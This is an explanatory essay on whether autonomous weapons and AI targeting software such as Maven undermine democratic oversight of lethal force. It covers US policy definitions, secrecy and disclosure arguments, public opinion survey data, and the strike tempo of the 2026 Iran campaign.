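# Democratic Oversight of Lethal Force and the Rapid Development of Autonomous Weapons

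## Autonomous weapons and the chain of democratic responsibility

Democratic oversight of lethal force means that people outside the military's chain of command, especially elected legislators, find out how the armed forces kill in the country's name, question the responsible officials and change what those officials do. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments develop these weapons largely in secret, try to bring them into service quickly, and use some of them at a pace that leaves little time for review. Critics conclude that the weapons conflict with democratic oversight. Governments tend to answer that internal rules and confidential reports to a few legislators together provide enough oversight.

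Estimates of how common autonomous weapons are depend on which weapons they include. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. By September, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already developing and using weapons that could select and strike targets unaided. These accounts can both be true, because ships have carried guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves since 1980, while weapons that search open country for targets are newer and rarer.

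### Weapons and targeting software

The most influential definitions of autonomous weapons come from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* ("the Directive"), which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the 2012 definition spread widely in international debate and that the revision barely changed it. The new text drops "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

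The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking it. A standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on a ship's deck. Once a sailor has switched it to automatic, it detects an incoming missile, calculates whether the missile threatens the ship, and fires. It is autonomous even though a sailor can stop it, because the Directive includes "operator-supervised" weapons that need no further input to fire. Other sources use the terms more loosely. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, calls supervised weapons "semi-autonomous" but classes Phalanx as fully autonomous because a person's ability to monitor and react falls so far short of the machine's.

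Under the Directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target after a gunner selects it and fires. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, so the hardware alone cannot guarantee that they will hit the chosen target. The Directive therefore relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only that target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The operator may also select a particular group, such as a single formation of tanks, but not a class of target, such as any tank of a given model.

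Targeting software finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. US forces, for example, use the Maven Smart System to combine feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors and mark possible targets for analysts. The Directive does not define this kind of software, though it lists some of the same functions for semi-autonomous weapons, which may cue potential targets to their operators and prioritize selected ones. But it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to exclude software in a command post. If so, the policy governs target ranking inside a missile launcher but not on an analyst's computer.

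No internationally binding definition of an autonomous weapon exists, though states came closer to one in 2026. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a description of a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, without intervention by its operator. In the United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair calls this a "working characterization" and explains that it depends on the system's capability, regardless of its designers' purpose. The US test for a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intended use. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose owner intends to use it only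 under an operator's direction, could therefore be autonomous under the expert group's description and semi-autonomous under the US test.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari writes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in a network of sensors and launchers, one component may spot a target, another confirm it and another fire, and these roles may change with circumstances. It is therefore not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon, which makes it harder for overseers to approve a weapon before use. In November the treaty's members failed to agree on negotiating binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states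 will then decide on its legal force.

### One strike, stage by stage

US forces divide a strike on a fleeting target, such as a truck carrying a rocket launcher, into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Finding the truck means searching drone video, radar returns and intercepted radio traffic for something that might be it. Image-recognition software can do much of this, and can search far more video than a room of analysts could. To fix the truck, analysts confirm what and where it is, often by checking one sensor against another, and software can do the matching. Tracking means keeping the truck in view as it drives off. Software does this well until the truck passes under a bridge or joins a queue of similar trucks.

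Most of the judgment happens in the "target" stage. Staff choose a weapon, estimate who else might die, and check the plan against the law of war and the rules of engagement, the military's own instructions on when its forces may fire. A commander then approves or refuses. Software can propose the weapon, estimate the blast, and move the truck up or down a list. During the engagement, software may time the shot and guide the missile. In the final stage, assessment, someone examines new images to see whether the strike destroyed the launcher and whether it hurt anyone else. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but they don't show what is under the rubble.

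Before anyone fires a semi-autonomous missile at a truck, a person has chosen that truck. With targeting software, a person still chooses the truck, but from a list that the software has already narrowed. With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves an area, a period of time and a description of what to attack, and the weapon then finds, selects and engages targets itself. The human decision comes earlier and is more general, and no one may have looked at the particular truck that the weapon attacks.

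The US Directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. Under the policy, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for more input. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks on 31 August, Ireland's delegate argued that the longer a system operates in space and time, the more the operator's original assessment of the target degrades. For example, a road that carries only military traffic at noon may also carry civilians by evening.

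### Who answers to whom

In a democracy, the authority to use lethal force passes down a chain. Voters elect a legislature, which makes laws, approves spending and usually has some say over going to war. The executive (the president or cabinet, and the defence ministry under them) directs the armed forces and buys their weapons. It gives commanders their missions, and commanders give operators either targets or limits within which to look for them. The top of the chain varies between countries. Americans choose their president in a separate election, while a British government falls if it loses the confidence of the House of Commons. In every democracy, though, those at each level delegate power to the level below and expect an account of how it is used. That account is worth little unless those who receive it can check it and act on it.

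The information needed at each link in the chain depends on who is being judged. A commander judging an operator must know what the operator saw on the screen, how long there was to react, and whether the weapon behaved as the operator was trained to expect. The executive judging a commander must know what limits of time, place and target the commander set, and whether the weapon was being used for something its makers had tested. Senior commanders should be able to answer the question about testing, because the Directive requires them to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval. Legislators judging the executive need to know which weapons it has approved and on what test evidence, which of its own rules it has set aside, where it has used the weapons, and whom they have killed. Voters need less information, but they must know whether their representatives asked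 such questions and what they did with the answers.

The legislature's information about an attack starts with the operator and passes up through the people whose conduct it concerns. This is also a problem with ordinary bombings, but autonomy adds a machine that nobody can question. If the operator cannot explain why the weapon attacked one truck and spared another, the commander cannot explain it to the minister, and the minister cannot explain it to the legislature. The Directive tries to prevent this by requiring data sources and technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and displays that show operators the system's status.

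Lawyers disagree about how serious the break is. Some fear an accountability gap, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person had intended it, but no person did. *Warfare* gives the partial reply that someone chose to use the weapon, and that person is a better candidate for blame than a tool, though it grants that blame may seem unfair where the machine's action was unpredictable. Democratic oversight requires less proof than a criminal conviction. A legislature doesn't have to prove intent to ask a commander why he sent an unpredictable weapon into a populated area, but it does need a record of what he knew about the weapon at the time.

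Much of what the Pentagon calls review is the executive branch overseeing itself. Under Secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve new autonomous weapons, and the working group that advises them admits only federal employees and serving military personnel. The kind of oversight that matters to voters requires someone outside the chain of command.

Outside overseers can act before, during or after the use of force. Beforehand, a legislature can withhold money, write conditions into law or demand test results. During the use of force, it can oversee a campaign over weeks or months, when a pattern of mistakes might show up in time for someone to stop it. No committee has ever supervised an individual attack that lasts forty seconds. Afterwards, legislators, courts and journalists can examine what happened, but they cannot undo the deaths.

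### Public and cleared disclosure

The information overseers use may be public or secret. Under public transparency, any voter, reporter or foreign government can read it. Under cleared disclosure, only a smaller group can read it, such as the members and staff of a defence committee, and they are not allowed to share it.

The United States publishes its directive on autonomous weapons but discloses little about what the Pentagon has done under it. At a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, an official was asked whether any weapon had gone through the review that the 2012 version prescribed. He said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. However, the law requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense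 committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A legislative committee cleared to see classified information can know much that voters do not, which is enough for some purposes, such as questioning officials in closed session or cutting a budget line. But it cannot explain to voters why it acted, and they cannot tell whether it pressed officials hard or filed the report unread. Disclosure to cleared committees can therefore preserve the legislature's oversight of the executive even as voters become less able to hold the legislature accountable.

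### Two kinds of speed

Arguments about speed often confuse two kinds of speed that put pressure on different people. Fielding speed is how fast a weapon goes from idea to operational use, which takes months or years. Engagement speed is how fast it finds and attacks a target in battle, which may take seconds.

A weapon can be developed slowly and still act quickly, or the reverse. Phalanx spent years in development, long enough for engineers to test it and for Congress to argue over its cost, yet it leaves a sailor only moments to intervene. A military could install targeting software within weeks and then let its analysts spend days on each recommendation. The Directive has a separate exception for each kind of speed. It exempts certain supervised weapons from its most senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks"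 and fire only at objects, such as missiles. Another clause lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive that review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need".

When a weapon is fielded quickly, testers, lawyers and legislators have less time to review it before it is used. Governments are deliberately seeking faster fielding. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a 2026 briefing on a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study of how and why states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI sooner. When a weapon engages targets quickly, the operator and the commander have less time to make decisions. The two problems need different remedies, because a longer hearing in Congress will not give a sailor more seconds to decide, and giving the sailor a better screen will not help Congress learn what the Pentagon has bought.

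Software updates complicate the distinction. The Directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon rapidly, partly so that they can correct unintended behaviour. A military can also use this ability between battles to change how a weapon picks its targets. A version substantially different from the approved one needs new approval, and someone in the department has to judge whether the difference is substantial in the time available during a war.

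## Why democratic values are said to require openness about lethal force

The belief that autonomous weapons conflict with democratic oversight rests on an older argument about force in general, to which the weapons add a last step:

1. The armed forces use lethal force on behalf of citizens, who pay for it and in whose name it happens.
2. Citizens can consent to that force only if they know enough about it.
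3. When citizens delegate power to officials, someone outside those officials' control must be able to check how they use it.
4. Autonomous weapons move decisions about killing to places where neither voters nor legislators can see them.

If these arguments are right, a democracy that secretly deploys autonomous weapons is using force that its citizens have not consented to and that nobody can check on their behalf.

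### Consent, delegation and visibility

Few people on either side deny that soldiers act for citizens. *War and Democratic Constraint*, by the political scientists Matthew Baum and Philip Potter, describes the arrangement as one in which citizens hand over some of their sovereign power for a limited time and can replace representatives who misuse it. But acting on someone's behalf doesn't create a duty to tell them everything. A surgeon doesn't have to describe each cut, but the patient needs to know beforehand what the operation is and what could go wrong, and afterwards how it went.

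Consent to force can be general in the same way. Voters who elect a government that promises to buy long-range missiles have accepted the missiles without reading the guidance code. So consent doesn't require full information, but it is hard to give without some facts. A voter who doesn't know whether the country has autonomous weapons meant to kill people cannot have agreed to them. US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed such weapons, though they acknowledge defensive guns such as Phalanx. Voters also need a rough idea of the limits on lethal autonomous weapons and of whom those weapons have killed.

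Publishing these facts would not be enough by itself to hold governments to account. Baum and Potter argue that citizens can do so over foreign policy when a strong opposition has a motive to expose mistakes and a robust press can spread the news. Many citizens may also not want to know more. Hernes, who once headed Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes that most people accept the need for secrecy in foreign policy and that their wish to be informed "is not all that great". This may not amount to consent to secrecy, because people who have never learned what a secret programme does are poorly placed to decide that they don't need to know about it.

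The need for an outside check is a claim about how democracies should work, and many do not work that way. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) started from the expectation that British-style parliaments, other European parliaments and presidential congresses would oversee their militaries differently, but found wide variation within each type. Oversight depended on how many committees were responsible for it, how closely they focused on defence, and how far the executive controlled them. Many democracies have no committee devoted to defence alone. In the United States, War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, cites research showing that the Senate's foreign relations and armed services committees began holding fewer oversight hearings in the 1990s. That was long before the current generation of military AI, so removing the new weapons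 would not restore the oversight that critics want.

The claim that autonomy hides decisions is the only one specific to these weapons, and it is partly wrong. Legislators could not watch pilots choose targets either. An autonomous weapon can record what its sensors detected and which rule it applied, and investigators can replay that recording instead of relying on a pilot's fading memory. The choices people make beforehand, such as the training data and the limits on the weapon's use, also leave documents. Legislators can't see these choices mainly because governments classify the documents and because some software is hard to explain even to people with clearance. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination the double black box. The argument therefore supports opening test results, limits and strike records to outsiders more clearly than it supports banning autonomy.

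### The Pentagon's stated values

Critics often appeal to values that the Pentagon itself has endorsed. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed ethical principles for military AI after a year of work that included two public listening sessions. Its *AI Principles* states, in the sentence that best suits the critics, that any military advantage gained at the expense of the country's democratic values would be "self-defeating". In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reaffirming them a year later, the Department of Defense (2021) wrote that leading in military ethics and AI safety would "reflect our Nation's values" and build confidence among the American public. It applied the principles to all its AI, including autonomous systems.

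The principles support public openness less than critics might hope. They require a "traceable" AI system to have "transparent and auditable" methods, but the people who must understand those methods are "relevant personnel". None of the five principles mentions Congress, voters or publication. The board proposed that people remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the department left out "outcomes", which is what a legislator would be asking about after a strike killed the wrong people.

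The department's tone has since changed. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) discussed responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and told its AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. The department's website now files the 2020 announcement of the principles, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, in a "historical collection" that may be outdated. Neither step formally repeals the principles, but officials admitted to a congressional watchdog that some AI weapons and projects don't closely follow the department's guidance, Eisner (2026) reported on US public radio in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. By November, the department had renamed its AI office and redesigned the website, and experts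 were asking it to resume giving the public the kind of information the office used to supply, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

These documents show that the Pentagon has claimed democratic legitimacy for its AI, so it is fair to ask whether it has earned that legitimacy. But they don't show that the Pentagon ever promised openness to the public, so critics have to argue for openness itself and answer people who think it would do harm.

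### The case for secrecy and speed

Some military secrets save lives. In *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, Aftergood (2013), a critic of excessive classification, accepts that secrecy is justified for the identities of confidential sources, the details of current operations and the design of advanced military technology. Autonomous weapons often involve the last two. Suppose a weapon recognises rocket launchers by their outline and engine heat. If this method were published, an enemy could endanger soldiers by hiding a launcher's outline under a frame and tarpaulin, or endanger children by parking a heated decoy beside a school.

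That reasoning covers how a weapon recognises its targets, but it is much weaker for the weapon's existence, the name of the official who approved it or the number of people it has killed. Yet US rules have let officials keep almost anything secret. Under President Obama's 2009 order, an official could classify information if its release "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and the order defined damage simply as harm. The official had to be able to describe the harm, but the order did not require them to do so.

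Aftergood shows how unreliable such predictions can be. In 1976 a Senate committee concluded that publishing the government's total intelligence spending would not damage national security, and recommended doing so. The government published the figure in 1997 and 1998. When Aftergood sued for the 1999 figure, the head of the CIA swore that disclosure could damage national security, and a court accepted this. In 2007 the government began publishing the total again, and by 2012 it was also releasing the amounts it had requested. An official's warning that disclosure will cause harm should be considered, but someone independent should be able to test it.

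People can authorise only what they know about. This limits another defence of the present system, which is that voters have already authorised the force by electing the president and the legislators who fund it, and can trust or replace them without a public debate about each weapon. The defence is a good argument against holding a referendum on each weapon, but it is weak when legislators did not know what the money was for. The January strategy assigns some AI projects to a classified annex. Members of Congress who have read the annex can be said to have approved those projects by funding them, but their constituents cannot.

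Military lawyers might add that the law already makes someone answerable through the doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander can be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is usually easy to identify, and one officer who fears prison may be more careful than a committee that shares the blame. However, the doctrine applies to crimes, and many deaths caused by faulty software will be accidents. The officials who decide whether to investigate often belong to the same armed forces as the commander. Even a fair trial deals with one commander's conduct and cannot settle whether the country should have bought the weapon.

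The hardest objection for critics to answer is that delay also kills. If a new gun could stop most of the drones that attack a base, soldiers may die there during every month that reviewers spend on it. The Department of War makes this argument more generally, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system won't do quite what its users intend. Its strategy lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers", and sets one project the goal of turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

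Whether speed saves lives depends on the weapon. A gun that fires only at incoming drones saves soldiers if it arrives early, and its mistakes will mostly waste ammunition. A weapon that searches for fighters in a town can kill the people it misidentifies, and early fielding means more of these mistakes. The January strategy treats both kinds alike and gives no estimate of lives saved or lost. Under it, officials must measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not how much it harms civilians. A department that tracks only those numbers would have trouble noticing if early fielding killed more people than it saved. The argument from delay, and the related one that China will not wait, are not reasons to oppose oversight after a weapon is in use.

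### Secrecy now, disclosure later

The political scientist Michael Colaresi has developed the best-known case for this kind of later oversight. He begins with what he calls the secrecy dilemma. A democracy needs secrets to succeed abroad, because an enemy who knows its plans can defeat them. It also needs public consent, because voters supply the money, soldiers and political support. But the secrecy that keeps plans from the enemy also lets leaders hide incompetence and corruption from voters. Voters know this, so when a leader says that secret evidence justifies a war, they can't tell whether the leader is honest and may refuse support even when the leader is telling the truth.

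Colaresi's solution is to let the government keep its secrets while secrecy matters, but to give institutions it doesn't control the power to reveal them later. A leader who plans to lie must then expect to be exposed and has more to fear than an honest one. Voters know this, so they have more reason to believe a leader's claims before they can check them. Oversight after the event should therefore make voters more willing to support and pay for military action, and make the country more successful in disputes.

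To test the theory, Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, collected data on three kinds of institution in democracies: freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, the legislature's powers of oversight, and the freedom of the press. He then compared how democracies fared in international disputes, using a statistical method known as the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. In its simplest form, each contestant has an ability, and the probability that A beats B is:

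P(A beats B) = ability of A ÷ (ability of A + ability of B)

Two equally able states would each have a 50% chance of winning, and a state twice as able as its opponent would win two disputes out of three. Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight of national security were more likely to win than democracies without it. They could also expect to inflict more casualties on the enemy, which suggests that oversight does not necessarily make a country gentler.

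His later work, from 2014, extended the results. According to *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018), it found that states with stronger after-the-event oversight had higher military spending, more public support for military action and more success in crises. But as far as the article's authors knew, nobody had tested a central part of the theory, that these democracies can keep more secrets before that oversight takes place. The article looks for evidence in cases where democracies mobilised forces without announcing it. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because those with good freedom-of-information laws may have other strengths, such as competent civil services, that help them win.

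Strong institutions may also neglect foreign policy. In her review of Colaresi's book, Hernes notes that oversight committees seldom examine it and mostly deal with surveillance of the state's own citizens. Oversight can even reduce accountability, and Patty and Turner (2021), in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policy Making*, use a theoretical model to ask when this happens. In the model, an expert recommends a policy to an overseer who has different goals and can accept or reject it. The results depend on how far their goals diverge, how much is at stake and how uncertain the right choice is. An official who expects a hostile hearing might, for instance, keep a person approving every target because it will look better later, even if that person has no time to think.

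Colaresi studied disputes between states, so his results don't automatically apply to weapons that act at machine speed. His theory suits them in one respect, because the threat of exposure influences the people who decide, perhaps months before an attack, whether to field a weapon and where to use it. Legislators therefore don't have to intervene during an attack that lasts only seconds.

The theory depends on having records to disclose. A cabinet meeting leaves minutes, but a drone that explodes on its target leaves only what it transmitted beforehand. Disclosure must also come early enough for people to act on it. If a government releases its files on a faulty weapon after 20 years, the minister who approved it will have retired, and engineers will have replaced its software many times. The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, so even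 a review that takes a year may describe a system no longer in use. Meanwhile, software can repeat a mistake in every copy of the weapon until someone notices, whereas a pilot who confuses water tankers with fuel trucks may do so once or twice before someone corrects him.

Colaresi's results therefore support laws that make the military keep detailed records and release them within months. They give little support to a government's promise to explain itself decades later. Quicker release may be getting easier. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial of AI in classification, which a Pentagon memo presents as a cure for the "dysfunction" of outdated classification and declassification procedures. However, the same tools could also help officials classify more documents more quickly.

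### The political cost of war

Leaders risk losing votes when soldiers they send into danger die. The worry is that if machines replace soldiers, leaders will use force more readily and fewer people will ask them why. Remotely piloted drones provide the closest evidence because their crews are also out of the enemy's reach.

Libya in 2011 is the clearest case. US law requires a president to end the involvement of US forces in hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves it. President Obama kept US forces in the air campaign there past that limit without approval. By then, armed drones were carrying out some of the American strikes. His administration told Congress that it did not need approval because the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the law, partly because it involved no US ground troops and little danger of US casualties. Presidents of both parties also used drones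 for years in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, relying mainly on the authorisation Congress had passed after the attacks of September 2001 rather than asking for a new one for each country.

But the problem predates drones. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days with piloted aircraft and cruise missiles and lost nobody to enemy fire, and President Clinton also passed the 60-day mark without specific authorisation from Congress. Both wars suggest that low risk to a country's own forces weakens the legislature's control over the use of force, whether or not there is a pilot on board. Neither war shows how many strikes happened only because drones were available. Some drone strikes replaced commando raids or heavier bombing, which might have killed more people.

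Autonomy could make lethal force even easier to use politically. A drone patrol needs pilots, sensor operators and analysts, and a shortage of any of them limits how many drones can fly. Autonomous weapons need fewer people for each attack. That leaves fewer people who might object to an attack, report it to an inspector or testify about it later, so oversight loses some of the witnesses it relies on. A legislature can make force politically harder to use without putting soldiers in danger, for example by requiring a vote to continue a campaign whatever the risk to its own side.

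### Public support for military AI in nine countries

If openness matters because force needs citizens' consent, it helps to know what citizens would consent to. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Finland, Taiwan and China. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region.

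Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not. Within each set, one use supported human decisions, one kept a person in the loop and one left the AI to act alone. The average ratings in four of the countries were as follows.

| Use of AI | Lethal | Role of AI | US | UK | Germany | Spain |
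|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Decision support | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.30 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | No | Person in the loop | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts alone | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| Identify possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | Decision support | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.22 |
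| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | Person in the loop | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.12 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts alone | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.87 |

In all nine countries, people supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones and gave the lowest rating to the weapon that kills without human intervention. Even so, that weapon's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. (The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, which is too low for a scale that starts at 1.) The question's wording was also fairly mild, since it described a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield and did not mention civilians or mistakes.

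Americans strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging 6.05 out of 7, but they were more lenient when rating the autonomous weapon, which scored slightly above the middle of the scale. Some may have assumed that a person would still be in charge of a "defense system", and others may hold the principle but make an exception for defence.

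Jungherr and colleagues also found that belief in AI's benefits for society was the attitude most strongly associated with support. Each extra point on that 7-point scale went with 0.45 points more support for military AI overall, while each extra point of willingness to use military force went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to autonomous killing had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together, though it did go with lower support for the autonomous weapon. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they wanted their own side to have something so powerful, but a survey taken at one time can't establish whether that is the reason.

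The main limitation for the argument about oversight is that none of the reported questions covered it. Someone who thinks AI should help to find targets may want the government to publish every strike, or none. The high ratings can't count as consent to secrecy, since respondents judged uses the survey had just described to them. Even with those descriptions, many felt unable to judge. Respondents could answer that they could not assess a use, and 221 of the 1,000 Americans and 326 of the 1,000 French gave no rating for the autonomous weapon. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Israel and Russia, where people have closer experience of war.

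An experiment could measure the demand for oversight directly. Researchers would describe the same weapon to all participants but tell only half of them that an independent body will publish the weapon's mistakes within a year. If Colaresi is right, that half should be more willing to support the weapon.

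## How speed shrinks human review of each target

Legislators who question a strike afterwards need an officer who considered it beforehand and can explain the decision. With targeting software, a person still makes that decision but may have to review many more targets in a day. Unless the military adds reviewers at the same rate, each target gets less attention, and the officer who approved the strike will be less able to explain the decision.

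### What Maven does and what people still check

The Maven Smart System, the main targeting software of the US forces, grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the project's engineers trained algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage to detect people and vehicles, and the military took the algorithms to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests. Palantir, a data company, replaced it and supplied the present software.

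Some of the time Maven saves used to go to manual copying rather than judgment. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) describes a video in which the Pentagon's AI chief said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the number of systems replaced as "six, eight, ten". Copying coordinates protects nobody, but each handover also put the target in front of someone new, who might have noticed that the barracks had a playground.

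The software can now help at every step up to approval, though each step still contains a question for a person.

| Step | What the software can do | What the reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mark an object in an image or video | Is it what the label says it is? |
| Confirmation | Match it with other intelligence | Are the other reports recent, and do they come from separate sources? |
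| Civilian check | Search lists of protected sites nearby | Who is there now, and what is missing from the lists? |
| Choice of weapon | Recommend an aircraft and a munition | Would a smaller bomb or a later hour spare people? |
| Legal review | Suggest legal grounds for the strike | Is the expected civilian harm excessive for the military gain? |
| Approval | Put the file in front of a commander | Should the strike go ahead? |

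In tests, the early detection software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The Pentagon has since added newer models, including Anthropic's chatbot Claude, so critics who still put the accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60% may be relying on old tests.

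Even a good detector needs checking when its targets are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region carry rocket launchers. Software that finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles will mark 90 launchers and 99 harmless vehicles. More than half of its detections are wrong, so someone has to look at all 189 closely enough to tell which are real.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

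The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the CSIS think-tank analysis *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first 96 hours. The declaration, which Just Security quotes, was filed in June in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's company.

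The White House counted more than 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel's military counted about 4,000 over 38 days. The combined total is about 17,000.

| Period | Targets | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, US | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours, US | 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
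| 38 days, US | 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 38 days, US and Israel | 17,000 | 3 minutes 13 seconds |

These figures are averages, and what counts as a "target" varies. One target can be a whole base, and Israel's 4,000 targets contained about 6,700 separate components, which it attacked about 10,800 times with 18,000 bombs. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, warns that militaries follow no common standard when they publish such numbers. For example, US defence officials said the US and Israel had struck 15,000 targets by day 14. CSIS attributes more than half of those to Israel, which is hard to reconcile with Israel's final count of 4,000 unless the officials were counting attacks or components.

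The campaign was still exceptionally fast. Airwars calculated that the two countries declared more targets in the first 100 hours than the US-led coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months. Israel averaged about 478 targets a day in Gaza in October 2023. The campaign closest in pace was Israel's attack on Lebanon in September 2024, with 1,600 targets on the first day and far fewer within a week.

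Software was only one reason for the pace in Iran. Once the allies had weakened Iran's air defences, their aircraft could fly almost anywhere and drop cheaper, more plentiful bombs. But software removes an older limit on bombing, the supply of targets. Before October 2023, according to the Israeli magazine +972, Israel's air force would run out of targets of military value if it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An air force that runs short must slow down, which gives political leaders a natural moment to ask what the bombing has achieved. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that targeting systems don't address that question and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

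### How long each review could have taken

The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment equals the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours spent on each:

reviewers at work = targets per hour × hours per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 41.7 an hour. Reviewing each for an hour would take 42 people working at once, or 125 people over three eight-hour shifts. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 7 people at once, or 21 over the day. An armed force of more than a million could find 125 reviewers, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed.

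Review takes more people when each target needs several specialists. If an intelligence analyst, a weapons planner and a lawyer each spend an hour on every target, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day takes 375 people. Adding commanders is harder than adding analysts, because sending a decision to a senior officer is meant to restrict it to the few people who hold that rank. A single general approving all 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds for each, even working 24 hours without a break. In practice, the general must approve targets in batches or let more junior officers decide, and a legislature could usefully ask which happened.

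The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, but the military has been trying to reduce the number it needs. In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Twenty people working eight hours each could spend just under ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and that time would have to cover all the targeting work. A later goal for the exercise was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 soldiers 72 seconds per decision, though not every tactical decision is a decision to strike.

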